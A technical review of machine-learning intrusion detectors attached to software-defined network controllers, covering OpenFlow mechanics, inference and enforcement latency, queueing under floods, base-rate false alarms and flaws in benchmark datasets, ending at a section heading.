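# Reliability of machine-learning intrusion detection in software-defined networks: controller load, inference latency and transformer classifiers

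## How a learned detector is attached to an SDN controller

In software-defined networking (SDN), a central program called the controller decides how all the switches in a network forward traffic. In a conventional network, each switch or router decides this for itself. The controller runs in SDN's control plane, and the switches, which move the packets, make up the data plane. Cloud providers, companies and telecom operators all use SDN.

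The controller has a view of the whole network and can change the behaviour of any switch, so it is an obvious place to detect and stop attacks. Many researchers have attached a detector to it, a trained classifier that labels traffic as benign or as an attack, and have let the controller block whatever the detector flags. However, a slow detector can delay benign traffic, and a false positive can cut off a legitimate user.

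### Flow rules and OpenFlow messages

Controllers most often communicate with switches through a protocol called OpenFlow (Habib, Crandall and Doupé, 2025, *Revisiting SDN Resilience in Cloud and Enterprise Environments*). Under the OpenFlow switch specification (Open Networking Foundation, 2014), each switch holds one or more tables of flow rules. A flow is a set of packets that share the same source and destination addresses, ports and protocol. A flow rule contains a pattern to match against packet headers, a priority, counters for the packets and bytes that have matched, instructions such as "forward to port 3", and timeouts after which the switch deletes the rule. When several rules match a packet, the switch applies the one with the highest priority.

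A packet that matches no ordinary rule causes a table miss. The switch then drops the packet or sends it to the controller in a packet-in message, depending on its configuration. A switch with enough buffer memory can keep the packet and send only its first bytes (128 by default). The controller typically replies with a flow-mod, which adds, changes or removes a flow rule, and a packet-out, which releases the waiting packet.

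Installing rules on demand like this is called reactive installation. The controller can also install rules proactively, before any matching traffic arrives. Reactive installation lets the controller decide how to handle every new flow, but the first packet has to wait for a round trip to the controller. Packets that match a proactive rule never leave the data plane, so a detector that runs on packet-ins receives no information about them.

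Reactive installation also lets attackers flood the controller. By constantly changing the addresses or ports in their packets, they can make each packet look like a new flow and trigger a table miss and a packet-in. *MLDAS* (Benlloch, Romero and colleagues, 2026) lists this packet-in flooding among the weaknesses of detection in SDN. The Open Networking Foundation advises switch operators to limit traffic bound for the controller with a queue or a rate meter. This protects the connection, but a plain rate limit will also drop the first packets of legitimate users who connect during the flood.

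### Why some controllers stall

Four open-source controllers recur in research on detectors: POX and Ryu, which are written in Python, and ONOS and OpenDaylight, which are written in Java. Floodlight, also written in Java, appears less often. POX is popular for teaching, and *Performance analysis of SDN controllers* (2021) recommends it as an easy template for learning SDN. Python controllers suit detector prototypes because most machine-learning libraries are also in Python.

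Ryu does all its work on one operating-system thread. Packet-ins, timers and statistics collection share that thread, and each piece of code holds it until it finishes or explicitly yields. ONOS and OpenDaylight spread the same work over a pool of threads. *Resource versus Responsiveness* (Chakkour, Biswas and Gudla, 2026) measured the difference by running the same application on all three controllers in an emulated network of 500 hosts and 19 switches. The application changed the hosts' addresses every 60 seconds to defend against scanning, which gave the controller a burst of work each minute. It contained no detector. The round trip for a packet that needed a new rule took 0.13 ms on OpenDaylight, 0.16 ms on ONOS and 16 ms on Ryu.

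Ryu's median time from packet-in to flow-mod was 3.5 ms, about ten times that of the Java controllers, but one installation took 909 ms because it was waiting behind a burst. When Chakkour and colleagues made the burst code yield at intervals, the long waits became much shorter. This is good evidence that the shared thread caused the waits, rather than the address changes themselves.

In the same test, however, Ryu installed more rules per second than either Java controller (441, against 393 for ONOS and 355 for OpenDaylight) and used 107 MB of memory, while they used around 2 GB. An older benchmark, *SDN Controllers* (2019), found Ryu's round-trip times among the lowest of the controllers it compared, though the single-threaded controllers missed more flows. Problems start when one task holds the thread for a long time, as running a neural classifier can.

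### From table miss to blocking rule

Suppose an infected laptop opens a connection to a server. The first packet matches no rule, so the switch sends a packet-in to the controller. The controller computes a path, sends flow-mods to the switches along it and releases the packet. From then on the switches forward the flow, and the controller receives no further information about it unless it requests statistics.

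In *DeepIDS*, Tang, Mhamdi and colleagues (2020) built a detector for the POX controller. Once a second, a collector module requests flow statistics from every switch. It turns the replies into six features per flow and passes them to a small neural network, which labels each flow legitimate or anomalous. If a flow is anomalous, another module sends a flow-mod message that installs a rule to drop packets from the attacker's source address. The rule needs a higher priority than the existing forwarding rule, or the switch may keep forwarding the packets.

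Inference latency is the time the model takes to produce one verdict once its input is ready. Time to enforcement runs from the arrival of the first malicious packet until a switch applies the blocking rule, and it is usually much longer. MLDAS, the system of Benlloch and colleagues, runs inside Ryu and switches between several simple models, mostly decision trees. They report a detection delay of about 1.2 seconds, nearly all of it from the one-second polling interval, with prediction taking less than 0.2 seconds. This figure excludes the time needed to deliver the flow-mod. OpenFlow switches may also process messages out of order unless the controller sends a barrier message and waits for the reply, so the time when the controller sends a blocking rule is a poor estimate of when the rule takes effect.

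The features a detector can calculate depend on when it runs. At the packet-in, the controller has only the flow's first packet, which gives it the addresses, ports and protocol but no duration, packet count or gaps between packets. A detector that classifies the whole flow from this packet is also easy to evade. The attacker can send a harmless packet first and malicious ones afterwards, which Benlloch and colleagues call a misbehavior attack.

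Counters collected later carry more information, though less than some designers assume. The features in MLDAS include the variance of the gaps between packets and counts of TCP flags, the header markers that open and close connections. In a random forest trained on the data, these ranked second and third in importance, behind the number of packets per flow. The standard OpenFlow flow counters give only packets, bytes and duration, although Benlloch and colleagues describe their features as readily available through OpenFlow statistics. A detector that relies on gaps and flags therefore needs copies of the packets, or must estimate the gaps from successive polls.

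### Four places to run the model

The simplest design is a blocking call, in which the packet-in handler runs the classifier and installs a forwarding rule only if the flow is classified as benign. This blocks even the first packet of a flagged flow. But on Ryu or POX, the call also holds up everything else in the controller, including other packet-ins and replies to the echo requests that switches send to check that the controller is alive. On ONOS or OpenDaylight, a slow call occupies one thread, and other work continues until slow calls fill the thread pool. If packet-ins arrive faster than the model can classify them, as happens in a packet-in flood, the controller saturates and its queue keeps growing.

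If the model in a blocking call hangs, established flows continue under their existing rules until those expire, but new flows get no rule. The network then fails closed for new flows (it blocks traffic that has no verdict) rather than failing open (letting that traffic through), even if nobody chose that behaviour. If the hang lasts long enough for a switch to lose contact with all its controllers, the switch enters one of two modes defined in the OpenFlow specification. In "fail secure mode" it keeps its rules and drops only the packets meant for the controller. In "fail standalone mode" it behaves like an ordinary Ethernet switch, so the detector's blocking rules may no longer apply.

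The length of silence before a switch treats the controller as lost varies by product. The virtual switch that Juniper documents sends an echo request every 10 seconds on an idle connection and treats the controller as lost after 120 seconds without any message. A half-second pause would not trigger that timeout, but a hung model would. A 2016 bug report on Launchpad for the cloud platform OpenStack described how, when heavy load made the controller inaccessible, the default mode cleared the switches' rules and could disrupt the network. The developers fixed this by selecting secure mode.

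A polling application, such as DeepIDS or MLDAS, classifies traffic outside the forwarding path. Packets don't wait to be classified, but an attack also continues unhindered until the next poll. Tang and colleagues describe choosing the polling interval as a hard problem, because a long interval lets attack traffic build up in the switches and controller, while a short one keeps the controller busy collecting and classifying.

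A polling detector can still block the controller's thread. If the classifier runs inside Ryu and takes 0.2 seconds for a batch, packet-ins that arrive in that time have to wait, unless the programmer has moved the prediction to another thread or process. A low average processor load does not rule out such stalls. Ryu averaged only 19 per cent in the address-changing experiment, yet a rule took 909 ms to install. Benlloch and colleagues report an average load below 5 per cent and conclude that the overhead is negligible, but that average could also hide stalls. If a polling detector stops while the controller keeps running, forwarding continues and old blocking rules expire, so the network fails open, possibly unnoticed for some time.

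Running the model as a separate inference service, in its own process or on its own machine, protects the controller from the model's crashes and processor use. In *Autonomous Cyber Defense* (2026), such a service collects flow records every 60 seconds, classifies them by their similarity to known examples, and pushes blocking rules through Floodlight's web interface. The service blocks an attack as soon as it detects it, but an attack that begins just after one collection can run for most of a minute before the classifier receives any record of it.

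*SDNator is Not Another SDN Controller* (2026) works packet by packet instead. Programmable switches stream packets to the controller, which passes them to an anomaly detector called Kitsune and then blocks the addresses Kitsune returns by adding entries to the switches. By default, Kitsune trains on roughly the first 55,000 packets to learn what is normal, and it gives no protection until it finishes. The controller also has to relay the packet stream, which restores some of the load removed by moving the model off it. If the detection service fails, forwarding continues without detection. Overload is harder to spot than failure because the service keeps returning verdicts, but for flows that may have ended long before.

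The model can also run in the data plane. *FSNIC* (2026) places a flow-based detector in a SmartNIC, a network card with a programmable chip. It converts a small neural network into lookup tables, so each classification takes a short, fixed time and does not involve the host computer. The controller does no inference. A packet waits in the card only if forwarding depends on the classification, in which case a failed model can interrupt the link unless the card has a bypass. The chip's limited logic and memory restrict the size of the model, which is a serious constraint for transformers.

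### What a transformer reads

Many detectors use a random forest, which is a collection of decision trees. Each tree applies a series of threshold tests to the features of one flow ("more than 1,000 packets?", "shorter than two seconds?"), and the trees vote on its class. Classifying a flow takes little more than a few dozen comparisons per tree. The forest does not model the order of events, so any history must be supplied as a precomputed feature, such as the number of connections from the same host in the past minute.

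Recurrent networks read a sequence of flows one at a time and keep a hidden state, a list of numbers that summarises the earlier flows. They suit live traffic because each new flow requires just one update. But information from early in a long sequence tends to fade, and the steps cannot run in parallel.

A transformer processes a whole sequence at once and uses attention to relate its items to one another. For each item *i*, it computes three lists of numbers, called a query *qᵢ*, a key *kᵢ* and a value *vᵢ*. The weight that item *i* places on item *j* is exp(*qᵢ·kⱼ*/√*d*), divided by the sum of the same expression over all items, where *d* is the length of the lists. The output for item *i* is the weighted average of all the values. Training adjusts the network so that items that help the classification get large weights. Each item needs a weight for every item, including itself, so the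 number of weights grows with the square of the sequence length, from 100 for ten items to 10,000 for a hundred.

Intrusion detectors differ in what they treat as an "item", so papers on "transformer detectors" may have little in common. Some models take a single flow and treat its features as the items. *A Trust-Enhanced TabTransformer Framework for Intrusion Detection in Software-Defined Networks* describes a model of this type, in which attention relates, for example, the packet count to the duration. Such a model is a direct alternative to a random forest on the same table of numbers. Other models take a window, a fixed number of consecutive flows or packets, and treat each flow or packet as an item. Still others take packet bytes as input. If each byte is an item, the 128 bytes of a default packet-in require 16,384 weights in every attention computation. Encryption also hides most of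 the content beyond the headers.

Attention has the clearest rationale when the classifier receives a window of several flows. El Mahdaouy, Oualil and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Learning for Contextualized NetFlow-Based Network Intrusion Detection*, point out that many attacks leave evidence across several flows, as when an infected machine contacts its operator at intervals, and that classifying flows one by one discards this evidence. They conclude from their survey that context can meaningfully improve detection, but that the size and reliability of the gain depend heavily on careful evaluation. One requirement is causal masking, which prevents the model from using later flows to classify an earlier one. Without it, a model can score well on recorded data by using information that a live detector would not have.

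A window can also add delay. If the model needs 50 flows and the host has produced eight, the detector either waits for 42 more or pads the rest of the window. Waiting lengthens the time to enforcement without changing the inference latency, so a model that classifies a window in one millisecond can still be slow to stop an attack.

### Scoring the verdicts

Take an invented test with 1,000 flows, of which 100 are attacks.

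| | Detector flags it | Detector passes it |
|---|---|---|
| Attack (100) | 90 | 10 |
| Benign (900) | 18 | 882 |

Recall is the share of attacks that the detector flags, here 90 of 100, or 90 per cent. The false-alarm rate is the share of benign flows that it flags, 18 of 900, or 2 per cent. Precision is the share of alarms that are real attacks, 90 of 108, or 83 per cent. Precision depends on how common attacks are, so it would be far lower for the same detector on a network where only one flow in 10,000 is malicious.

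The F1 score combines precision and recall as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). It is 0.865 for the attack class and 0.984 for the benign class. Macro-F1 is the plain average of the two, 0.925, and is used to give rare classes equal weight. A detector that never raised an alarm would classify about 90 per cent of these flows correctly, but its macro-F1 would be 0.47.

Benlloch and colleagues report an accuracy of 99.9999 per cent for their decision tree, but elsewhere they report a recall of 91 per cent and a false-alarm rate of 8 per cent. The two sets of results cannot describe the same model on the same data, because overall accuracy always lies between the recall and the share of benign flows classified correctly, which here are 91 and 92 per cent. The difference matters because MLDAS signals an attack when three flows in a batch of 100 look malicious. With a false-alarm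 rate of 8 per cent and independent errors, about 99 per cent of entirely benign batches would trigger an alarm. The system raised no alarm in live tests with pings and file downloads, so the lower scores probably do not describe the deployed model on that traffic, although such traffic is an easy test.

### What reliability requires

A score of this kind addresses only one of four requirements for a reliable detector in SDN. First, the detector's verdicts must be correct, with high recall and few false alarms on the traffic of the network where it runs. Second, they must be timely, measured by the time to enforcement relative to how fast the attack does damage. A one-second delay may be fine for password guessing but too long for a flood. Third, the detector must not harm the controller. Testing this requires comparing the delay of new flows, including the slowest one per cent, with the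 detector on and off, both during an attack and in quiet periods. Fourth, the consequences must be tolerable when a verdict is wrong or fails to arrive.

Improving one aspect of a detector can easily worsen another. Waiting for more packets gives the classifier better evidence, but it also gives the attacker more time. Frequent polling shortens the delay but adds to the controller's load.

The consequences of a classification error depend less on the model than on the rule the controller installs in response. Blocking a source address cuts off everything behind it, and if the attacker forged the address, the block affects its real users. *Safeguard* (2026) recommends separate safeguard rules to limit the decisions of a data-driven policy model in SDN, because a model driven purely by data "will always have edge cases". OpenFlow's hard timeout is a simpler limit. If the controller sets one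 on a blocking rule, the switch removes the rule after the specified number of seconds, even if the controller has crashed.

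## What calculation predicts about delay, overload and false alarms

Simple arithmetic sets limits on how well a detector can work in SDN. The time to enforcement is the sum of four parts:

time to enforcement = feature collection + queueing + inference + rule installation

Feature collection lasts from the first malicious packet until the detector has the measurements it needs. Queueing is the time those measurements wait while the model processes earlier flows. After inference, rule installation lasts from the verdict until the switch applies the new rule.

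### Waiting for data

*End-to-End Performance Analysis of an Intelligent Zero-Trust Framework for SDN* (2026) gives realistic values for the last two parts. A neural detector with an attention layer classified 42 flows a second on a server processor, or about 24 ms per flow, and installing a rule took 3 to 15 ms.

Collection time depends on the design. If a detector polls the switches at a fixed interval and an attack starts at a random moment, the next poll comes half an interval later on average and a full interval later at worst. The table compares four designs, assuming 24 ms for inference, 10 ms for installation and no queue.

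| Design | Mean wait for data | Mean time to enforcement | Share due to inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocking call on the first packet | almost none | 34 ms | 71% |
| Polling every second | 0.5 s | 0.53 s | 4.5% |
| Collecting flow records every 60 seconds | 30 s | 30 s | 0.08% |
| Waiting for a five-minute flow to end | 5 min | 5 min | 0.008% |

With one-second polling, doubling the model's speed would cut the 534 ms delay by 12 ms. Polling twice as often would cut it by 250 ms, but would also double the requests to the switches and the number of flows to classify. Inference accounts for most of the delay only in the blocking call.

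The last row describes a common situation, because most intrusion datasets summarise each flow in a single record, with features such as total duration that are unknown until the flow ends. Puccetti and Ceccarelli (2025), in *On detection latencies of network intrusion detectors*, point out that a detector trained on such records would have to wait until the communication ends, when the attacker may already have finished. The attacker can also delay detection by keeping the connection open. An SDN controller can read a flow's counters earlier, but the model then receives partial totals after training on complete ones, so its benchmark score may no longer apply.

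Published figures for "latency" often cover only some of the four parts. Dash and Acken (2026), in *Intrusion Detection Latency*, reviewed 90 papers and found that the word could mean inference time, communication time, computation time or some combination. Claims about speed are therefore hard to compare. One paper could report 2 ms and another 1.2 seconds for the same detector if the first timed only the model and the second included the polling interval.

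Dash and Acken propose adding up three kinds of latency: the part the attacker controls, the part the detection system determines, and the part that follows detection. Counting the attacker's part is useful because someone who sends malicious packets slowly can delay detection however fast the model is. They also found that existing datasets lack some of the timestamps needed to calculate the total.

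Puccetti and Ceccarelli measure "attack latency", the time from the first malicious data point to the first one that the detector classifies correctly. Missed attacks have no latency, so a detector that catches only obvious attacks can have a low average. They therefore also report the share of attack sequences detected. Of the 17 papers they tabulate from dependability and security conferences, only three used any measure of time. Attack latency ends at detection, so in SDN the time to install rules still has to be added.

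### Load and queueing

A detector's load is the arrival rate multiplied by the service time. If *λ* flows arrive each second and the model needs *S* seconds for each, the load is *λS*. At a load of 0.7 the model is busy 70 per cent of the time, and at 1 it has no idle time. The service rate *μ* = 1/*S* is the number of flows the model can finish in a second, so the load is also *λ*/*μ*.

Delays build up well before the load reaches 1, because flows arrive irregularly and some arrive while the model is busy. The simplest queueing model gives the average delay *W*, which is the mean time a flow spends in the system, including waiting and inference. Little's law, a general result about queues, relates *W* to the arrival rate *λ* and the mean number of flows in the system *L* as *L* = *λW*. For example, if 30 flows arrive each second and each stays for a tenth of a second, three are present on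 average.

A new flow has to wait for the *L* flows ahead of it and then for its own inference. Each of these takes 1/*μ* on average, so

*W* = (*L* + 1)/*μ* = (*λW* + 1)/*μ*

Solving for *W* gives

*W* = 1/(*μ* − *λ*)

The table below gives the predicted delays for the detector that handles 42 flows a second. The last column gives the delay that the slowest one per cent of flows exceed, which in this model is 4.6 times the mean.

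| Arrivals per second | Load | Mean time in system | Slowest 1% take more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 24% | 31 ms | 0.14 s |
| 30 | 71% | 83 ms | 0.38 s |
| 40 | 95% | 500 ms | 2.3 s |
| 41 | 98% | 1 s | 4.6 s |
| 42 or more | 100% or more | grows without limit | grows without limit |

An increase from 30 to 40 arrivals a second raises the load by a third but makes the mean delay six times as long. A detector tested only in light traffic can therefore seem to have spare capacity when it is close to saturation.

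The formula applies to a single model that processes flows in order of arrival from a queue of unlimited length. It assumes that flows arrive independently at a steady average rate and that service times are exponentially distributed, with most short and a few very long. A neural network with a fixed input size takes nearly the same time for every flow. This halves the predicted waiting time in the queue, so the mean total delay would be about 54 ms at 30 arrivals a second and 262 ms at 40.

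Bursts have the opposite effect. If 42 flows arrive at the same instant, the model classifies the last one a second later, even if it is idle for the rest of the minute. Network traffic is often bursty, so the formula can easily underestimate delay on a real controller.

Near saturation, the result is also very sensitive to the service rate. The figure of 42 flows a second comes from a test of the model on its own, without any OpenFlow processing. If competition for the processor cut that rate by 10 per cent, to about 38, the queue at 40 arrivals a second would keep growing. Only a test on the running controller would show whether such a slowdown occurs.

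### Overload during a flood

If 100 new flows a second reach the same detector for one minute, 6,000 flows arrive and the model classifies 2,520, leaving about 3,480 in the queue. The last of them waits about 83 seconds. If arrivals then fall to 30 a second, the backlog shrinks by only 12 flows a second and takes nearly five minutes to clear. With a blocking call, new connections from legitimate users wait in the same queue, so a one-minute flood disrupts the network for about six minutes.

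A flood of this size is easy to produce because the load depends on the number of flows rather than the volume of traffic. A large download is one flow, however many packets it contains, but every packet in a packet-in flood can be a new flow. The detector therefore has the most work during an attack.

The controller's other work grows at the same time. Chakkour and colleagues estimate that new connections create work proportional to *λ*(*C* + *H*), where *C* is the work of computing a path and *H* is the number of switches along it. A blocking call to the detector adds the work of inference to *C* + *H*. If a single-threaded controller needed 3 ms to handle a new flow without the detector and 27 ms with it, its capacity would fall from about 330 new flows a second to 37.

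Polling detectors have a similar problem, because their load depends on how many entries are in the switch tables at each poll. If every flow in the flood leaves a rule that expires after 10 seconds, 100 new flows a second will keep about 1,000 rules in the table. A detector that polls every second and classifies every entry must then produce 1,000 verdicts a second, ten times the arrival rate. At 2 ms per verdict, each one-second interval would require two seconds of computing. MLDAS, the system of Benlloch and colleagues, also reassesses its candidate models after every 200 flows, which adds work during a flood.

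Real queues have limited space. If the detector above had room for 420 flows, none would wait more than about 10 seconds, but at 100 arrivals a second it would leave 58 per cent of them unclassified. The operator then has to decide whether to let those flows through (fail open) or block them (fail closed).

A backlog can also create more work. When a connection request gets no reply, the sender tries again, and each attempt that arrives before the switch has a rule causes another packet-in. The formula omits this effect because it assumes that delays don't affect arrivals. A controller can avoid some of the extra work by recognising repeated requests for a flow already in the queue.

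### Window length and batch size

A transformer's service time depends on its window length *n* and its width *d*, the number of values representing each item. Attention requires computation proportional to *n*²*d*. The other layers transform each item separately, which requires computation proportional to *nd*². Doubling the window quadruples the computation for attention but only doubles it for the other layers. The other layers account for most of the computation when the window is much shorter than the width, as it usually is when the items are flows.

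Moczkodan and Ragab (2026), in *Do Transformers Actually Help Intrusion Detection?*, tested a transformer of width *d* = 128 on windows of 20 flows plus one extra item that gathers information for the verdict, so *n* = 21. In each transformer layer, comparing the items and averaging their values takes about 2*n*²*d* multiplications, or 113,000, and the remaining steps take about 8*nd*², or 2.75 million. The first figure grows with the square of the number of items, but here it is about 4 per cent of the total, and it would equal the second at about 512 items.

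Moczkodan and Ragab's timings fit this estimate. The model took 0.65 ms per window of 5 flows and 3.89 ms per window of 50, a sixfold increase for a window ten times as long. If the quadratic term had dominated, the increase would have been closer to a hundredfold. They note that the term is "not yet dominant" at these lengths, although they later blame it for the model's latency. A small convolutional network that processes each flow before the transformer also adds computation in proportion to the window length.

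*End-to-End Performance Analysis of an Intelligent Zero-Trust Framework for SDN* attributes its detector's slowdown in larger networks largely to the quadratic cost of attention. However, the model classifies one flow at a time from 32 features, so its input is the same length whatever the size of the network. Queueing is a more likely explanation. The paper estimates that a cheaper form of attention would speed up inference by 40 to 50 per cent, but it did not test this, and the estimate seems high for such a short input. Cheaper attention would help more in models that read packet bytes, where the input length *n* can reach hundreds or thousands.

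Batching, which means running several flows through the model in one call, can increase throughput much more. Each call spends a fixed amount of time on steps such as starting the computation and reading the model's weights from memory, and a batch needs these steps only once. Suppose that 20 of the 24 ms are fixed and 4 ms depend on the flow, though this split would need measuring. A batch of 10 would then take 60 ms, raising throughput from 42 to 167 flows a second, enough to keep up with the flood of 100 flows a second.

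Batching delays the first flow in each batch, which has to wait for the others to arrive. For a batch of 10, this wait is 90 ms at 100 arrivals a second and 1.8 seconds at five. A better rule is to classify all waiting flows each time the model becomes free. With evenly spaced arrivals and the same assumed processing times, this gives batches of three or four flows at 100 arrivals a second, and a mean delay of about 50 ms. In light traffic, the model classifies each flow alone, without waiting for others.

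Batching also makes some published latencies misleading. Moczkodan and Ragab report 1.73 ms per window of 20 flows for their transformer, using batches of 128 windows on an A100, a data-centre graphics processor. This appears to be the time for the whole batch divided by 128. If so, the batch took about 220 ms, and no window in it was classified sooner. On a network producing 30 windows a second, filling the batch would take another four seconds. The result shows that the processor can classify about 580 windows a second in batches, but not how quickly it would classify a single window.

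### False alarms when attacks are rare

A fast detector is of little use if most of its alarms are false. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, showed that this can happen even with a very low false-alarm rate, because benign events vastly outnumber attacks. The calculation uses Bayes' theorem. If *p* is the share of items that are attacks (the base rate), *r* is the recall and *f* is the false-alarm rate, then

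precision = *pr* / (*pr* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

Axelsson considered a site with a few dozen computers that logged a million audit records a day. He assumed two intrusions a day, each affecting ten records, so 2 records in 100,000 were malicious. With perfect recall and a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000, about two-thirds of the alarms would be real. Lowering the recall to 70 per cent would reduce this only to 58 per cent. At a false-alarm rate of 1 in 1,000, only about 2 per cent of the alarms would be real, even with perfect recall. He concluded that the ability to suppress false alarms limits a detector's usefulness more than the ability to recognise attacks does.

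A year later, the journal version, *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, compared this requirement with published results. Several detectors of the time had false-alarm rates 10 to 1,000 times too high, though a few came close to the target. Axelsson also cited studies of operators in power stations and factories, which suggested that people stop trusting an alarm well before half of its warnings are false.

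The table applies the same formula to two more recent false-alarm rates, 0.04 per cent and 2.7 per cent, which Moczkodan and Ragab measured for the same transformer under two test procedures. It assumes a recall of 95 per cent in both cases.

| Share of items that are attacks | Precision at 0.04% false alarms | Precision at 2.7% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 5 | 99.8% | 90% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 70% | 3% |
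| 1 in 10,000 | 19% | 0.4% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 2% | 0.04% |

The first row is close to the mix in CIC-IDS2017, the dataset they used, where about 20 per cent of flows are attacks. Both detectors look usable with that mix. At one attack per 1,000 items, a network with a million items a day would get about 950 correct alarms a day from either detector, but one would raise 400 false alarms and the other 27,000.

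Axelsson worried that a security officer would learn to ignore the alarms. A controller that automatically blocks traffic acts on every alarm, so false alarms harm users. Suppose a user opens 100 flows and the detector's errors are independent. The user's chance of at least one false alarm is 4 per cent at a false-alarm rate of 0.04 per cent, and 94 per cent at a rate of 2.7 per cent. If the controller responds by blocking the source address, one false alarm cuts the user off. In practice, errors probably cluster on unusual applications, so fewer users would be affected, but those users would be affected repeatedly.

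During a flood, most new flows are malicious, so precision is high. If 70 per cent of flows are attacks, even the detector with the 2.7 per cent false-alarm rate has a precision of about 99 per cent. This doesn't protect legitimate users, because the detector still flags 2.7 per cent of their flows. Low precision is mainly a problem in quiet periods and queueing during attacks, so a test confined to either condition would miss one of the problems.

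To balance false alarms against delay, Puccetti and Ceccarelli recommend first setting the highest acceptable false-alarm rate and then measuring attack latency at that setting. Bayes' theorem can help set the rate if the operator knows the base rate of attacks and how many false blocks users will tolerate.

The base rate is often the hardest of these numbers to obtain. Axelsson called his own values subjective and said that future work should measure them. The base rate can also change by a factor of up to 1,000 depending on whether a scan of 1,000 ports counts as one attack or as 1,000 malicious flows. To predict precision on a particular network, an operator needs a labelled sample of its traffic, counted in the same units that the detector classifies.

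## Benchmark experiments with transformers and simpler models

Labelled traffic from working networks is scarce, so researchers usually evaluate detectors on public datasets recorded in laboratories. The makers of such a dataset run scripted attacks alongside artificial user activity, capture the packets, convert them into flow records, and label each record using the timetable of attacks. Other researchers then train a detector on some of the records and test it on the rest. A mistake in making the dataset affects every score obtained with it.

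### Three datasets and their errors

CIC-IDS2017 is one of the most widely used datasets. According to *Flow Exporter Impact on Intelligent Intrusion Detection Systems* (2024), the Canadian Institute for Cybersecurity simulated 25 users on a test network for five days and ran different attacks on different days. The program CICFlowMeter turned the packets into 2.8 million flow records with about 80 features each. Around 80 per cent of the records are benign, and the rest cover 14 types of attack. The test network was conventional, so the data include no packet-ins, flow rules or controller measurements.

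Engelen, Rimmer and Joosen, in *Troubleshooting an Intrusion Detection Dataset* (2021), traced many of the dataset's errors to CICFlowMeter. A TCP connection normally ends when both sides have sent a packet with a FIN flag, but the program closed the flow at the first of these packets. The leftover packets, usually one acknowledgement and the other FIN, became a separate flow with the same label. These fragments, which Engelen and colleagues call "TCP appendices", make up 25.9 per cent of the dataset and as much as half of some attack classes, so a detector can be scored as correct for classifying two packets that only close a connection as an attack.

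The labels are unreliable too. The dataset's makers labelled a flow as an attack if it ran between an attacker and a victim during a scheduled attack, even if the flow itself carried no attack. In many of the web-attack flows, the attacker sent no data at all. Engelen and colleagues relabelled such flows as "attempted", because a detector that classifies flows one at a time cannot tell them from ordinary failed connections. This reasoning is weaker for a transformer that reads a window of flows, since a run of failed connections can be good evidence of an attack.

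Engelen and colleagues rebuilt or relabelled more than 20 per cent of the records. Their classifiers then scored higher, so the errors had not simply inflated the earlier scores. *Network Intrusion Datasets* (2025) lists several repaired versions, but repair has limits. Standard flow meters split long connections into separate records at regular intervals, whereas *Evaluating ML-Based Anomaly Detection Across Datasets of Varied Integrity* (2024) notes that even the patched CICFlowMeter does not. Some classes are also very small. After *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (2026) removed duplicates and contradictory labels from a corrected release, only 104 web attacks remained, 32 of them for testing. Misclassifying one of those 32 changes recall by about three percentage points.

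InSDN, released in 2020, comes from an SDN testbed of four virtual machines. One ran the ONOS controller, one launched the attacks, one offered deliberately vulnerable services, and one emulated a small network. The dataset has about 344,000 flow records, and 80 per cent of them are attacks. Most of these are scans and floods, while the rarest class, in which an attacker gains control of a machine, has 17 records. The features again come from CICFlowMeter and describe only packets, so InSDN has no counts of packet-ins or rule installations and no record of the controller's processor load.

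The attacks in InSDN are also very easy to recognise. In *Innovative Deep Learning Methods and a Benchmarking Dataset for Intrusion Detection Systems*, Di Gennaro (2026) trained a decision tree that separated distributed floods from benign traffic with 99.6 per cent accuracy using one feature, the total length of the packet headers sent in reply. The password-guessing attacks had packet lengths in a very narrow range, probably because the scripts that generated them varied so little.

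Di Gennaro built KRONOS-SDN to correct some of these weaknesses. It covers seven days on an emulated company network with an ONOS controller, several switches, office clients, servers and simulated sensors. Activity rises in working hours and falls at night. Of the three datasets, only KRONOS-SDN includes data on the controller's condition, including processor load, memory use and network interrupts. These are measurements of the host computer, and the dataset has no ready-made log of packet-ins and flow-mods.

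KRONOS-SDN also has flaws. Its "flow table flooding" attack sends arbitrary data to the controller's OpenFlow port instead of valid OpenFlow messages, so the label does not mean that any flow table filled up. Here too, individual attack flows are easy to distinguish from normal ones. In a test on a million flows from the controller's machine, 222 of them attacks, a random forest raised one false alarm and missed one attack.

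| Dataset | Network | Size | Share of attacks | Controller data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIC-IDS2017 | Conventional, five days | 2.8 million flows | 20% | None |
| InSDN | Small SDN testbed | 344,000 flows | 80% | None |
| KRONOS-SDN | Emulated company SDN, seven days | 2.2 million one-minute windows | 11% | Host measurements |

### Scores above 99 per cent on InSDN

*Time Series Based Network Intrusion Detection using MTF-Aided Transformer* (Joshi and Gurusamy, 2025) reports one of the strongest results for a transformer in SDN. The model first divides the traffic level on each link into bands and calculates how often the level moves from one band to another, which produces a Markov transition field (MTF). A transformer then combines the MTFs with a map of which addresses communicate. On InSDN, the model reached an F1 score of 99.6 per cent, compared with 94.0 for an LSTM (the most common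 kind of recurrent network) and 93.2 for a random forest.

The gap widened when Joshi and Gurusamy randomly deleted 40 per cent of the flow data. The transformer still scored 98.0 per cent, while the LSTM fell to 78.6 and the forest to 73.6. This robustness would be valuable in a controller that receives incomplete statistics.

The forest's 93.2 per cent looks surprisingly low beside other results on InSDN. In *SDNGuardStack*, Ashikuzzaman, Abhi and colleagues (2026) obtained 99.97 per cent accuracy with a plain decision tree and 99.98 per cent with a combination of models. They also cite an earlier transformer by Ataa and colleagues that reached 99.02 per cent at separating attacks from benign traffic. The decision tree scored higher than this transformer, even though it had the harder task of identifying the type of attack.

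The tree had an unfair advantage because its inputs included source addresses and a flow identifier. In a small testbed, a model can learn which address belongs to the attacker, but that knowledge is useless on other networks. But after Di Gennaro removed addresses, ports and timestamps, a random forest still separated single-source denial-of-service attacks from benign traffic with 99.98 per cent accuracy. Joshi and Gurusamy gave their simpler models aggregated time series instead of the usual flow features, which may explain those models' low scores. Their transformer's map of communicating addresses could also reveal the attacker, and they did not test the model without it.

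Their tests of the model's parts partly support the transformer. With the transition tables in place, replacing the transformer with a simpler network lowered the F1 score from 99.6 to 92.5 per cent. However, the transformer without the tables scored 94.8 per cent, barely above the LSTM, so the advantage came from combining the transformer with the tables. The tests used a plain 80–20 split of the data.

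### Sequences with only one item

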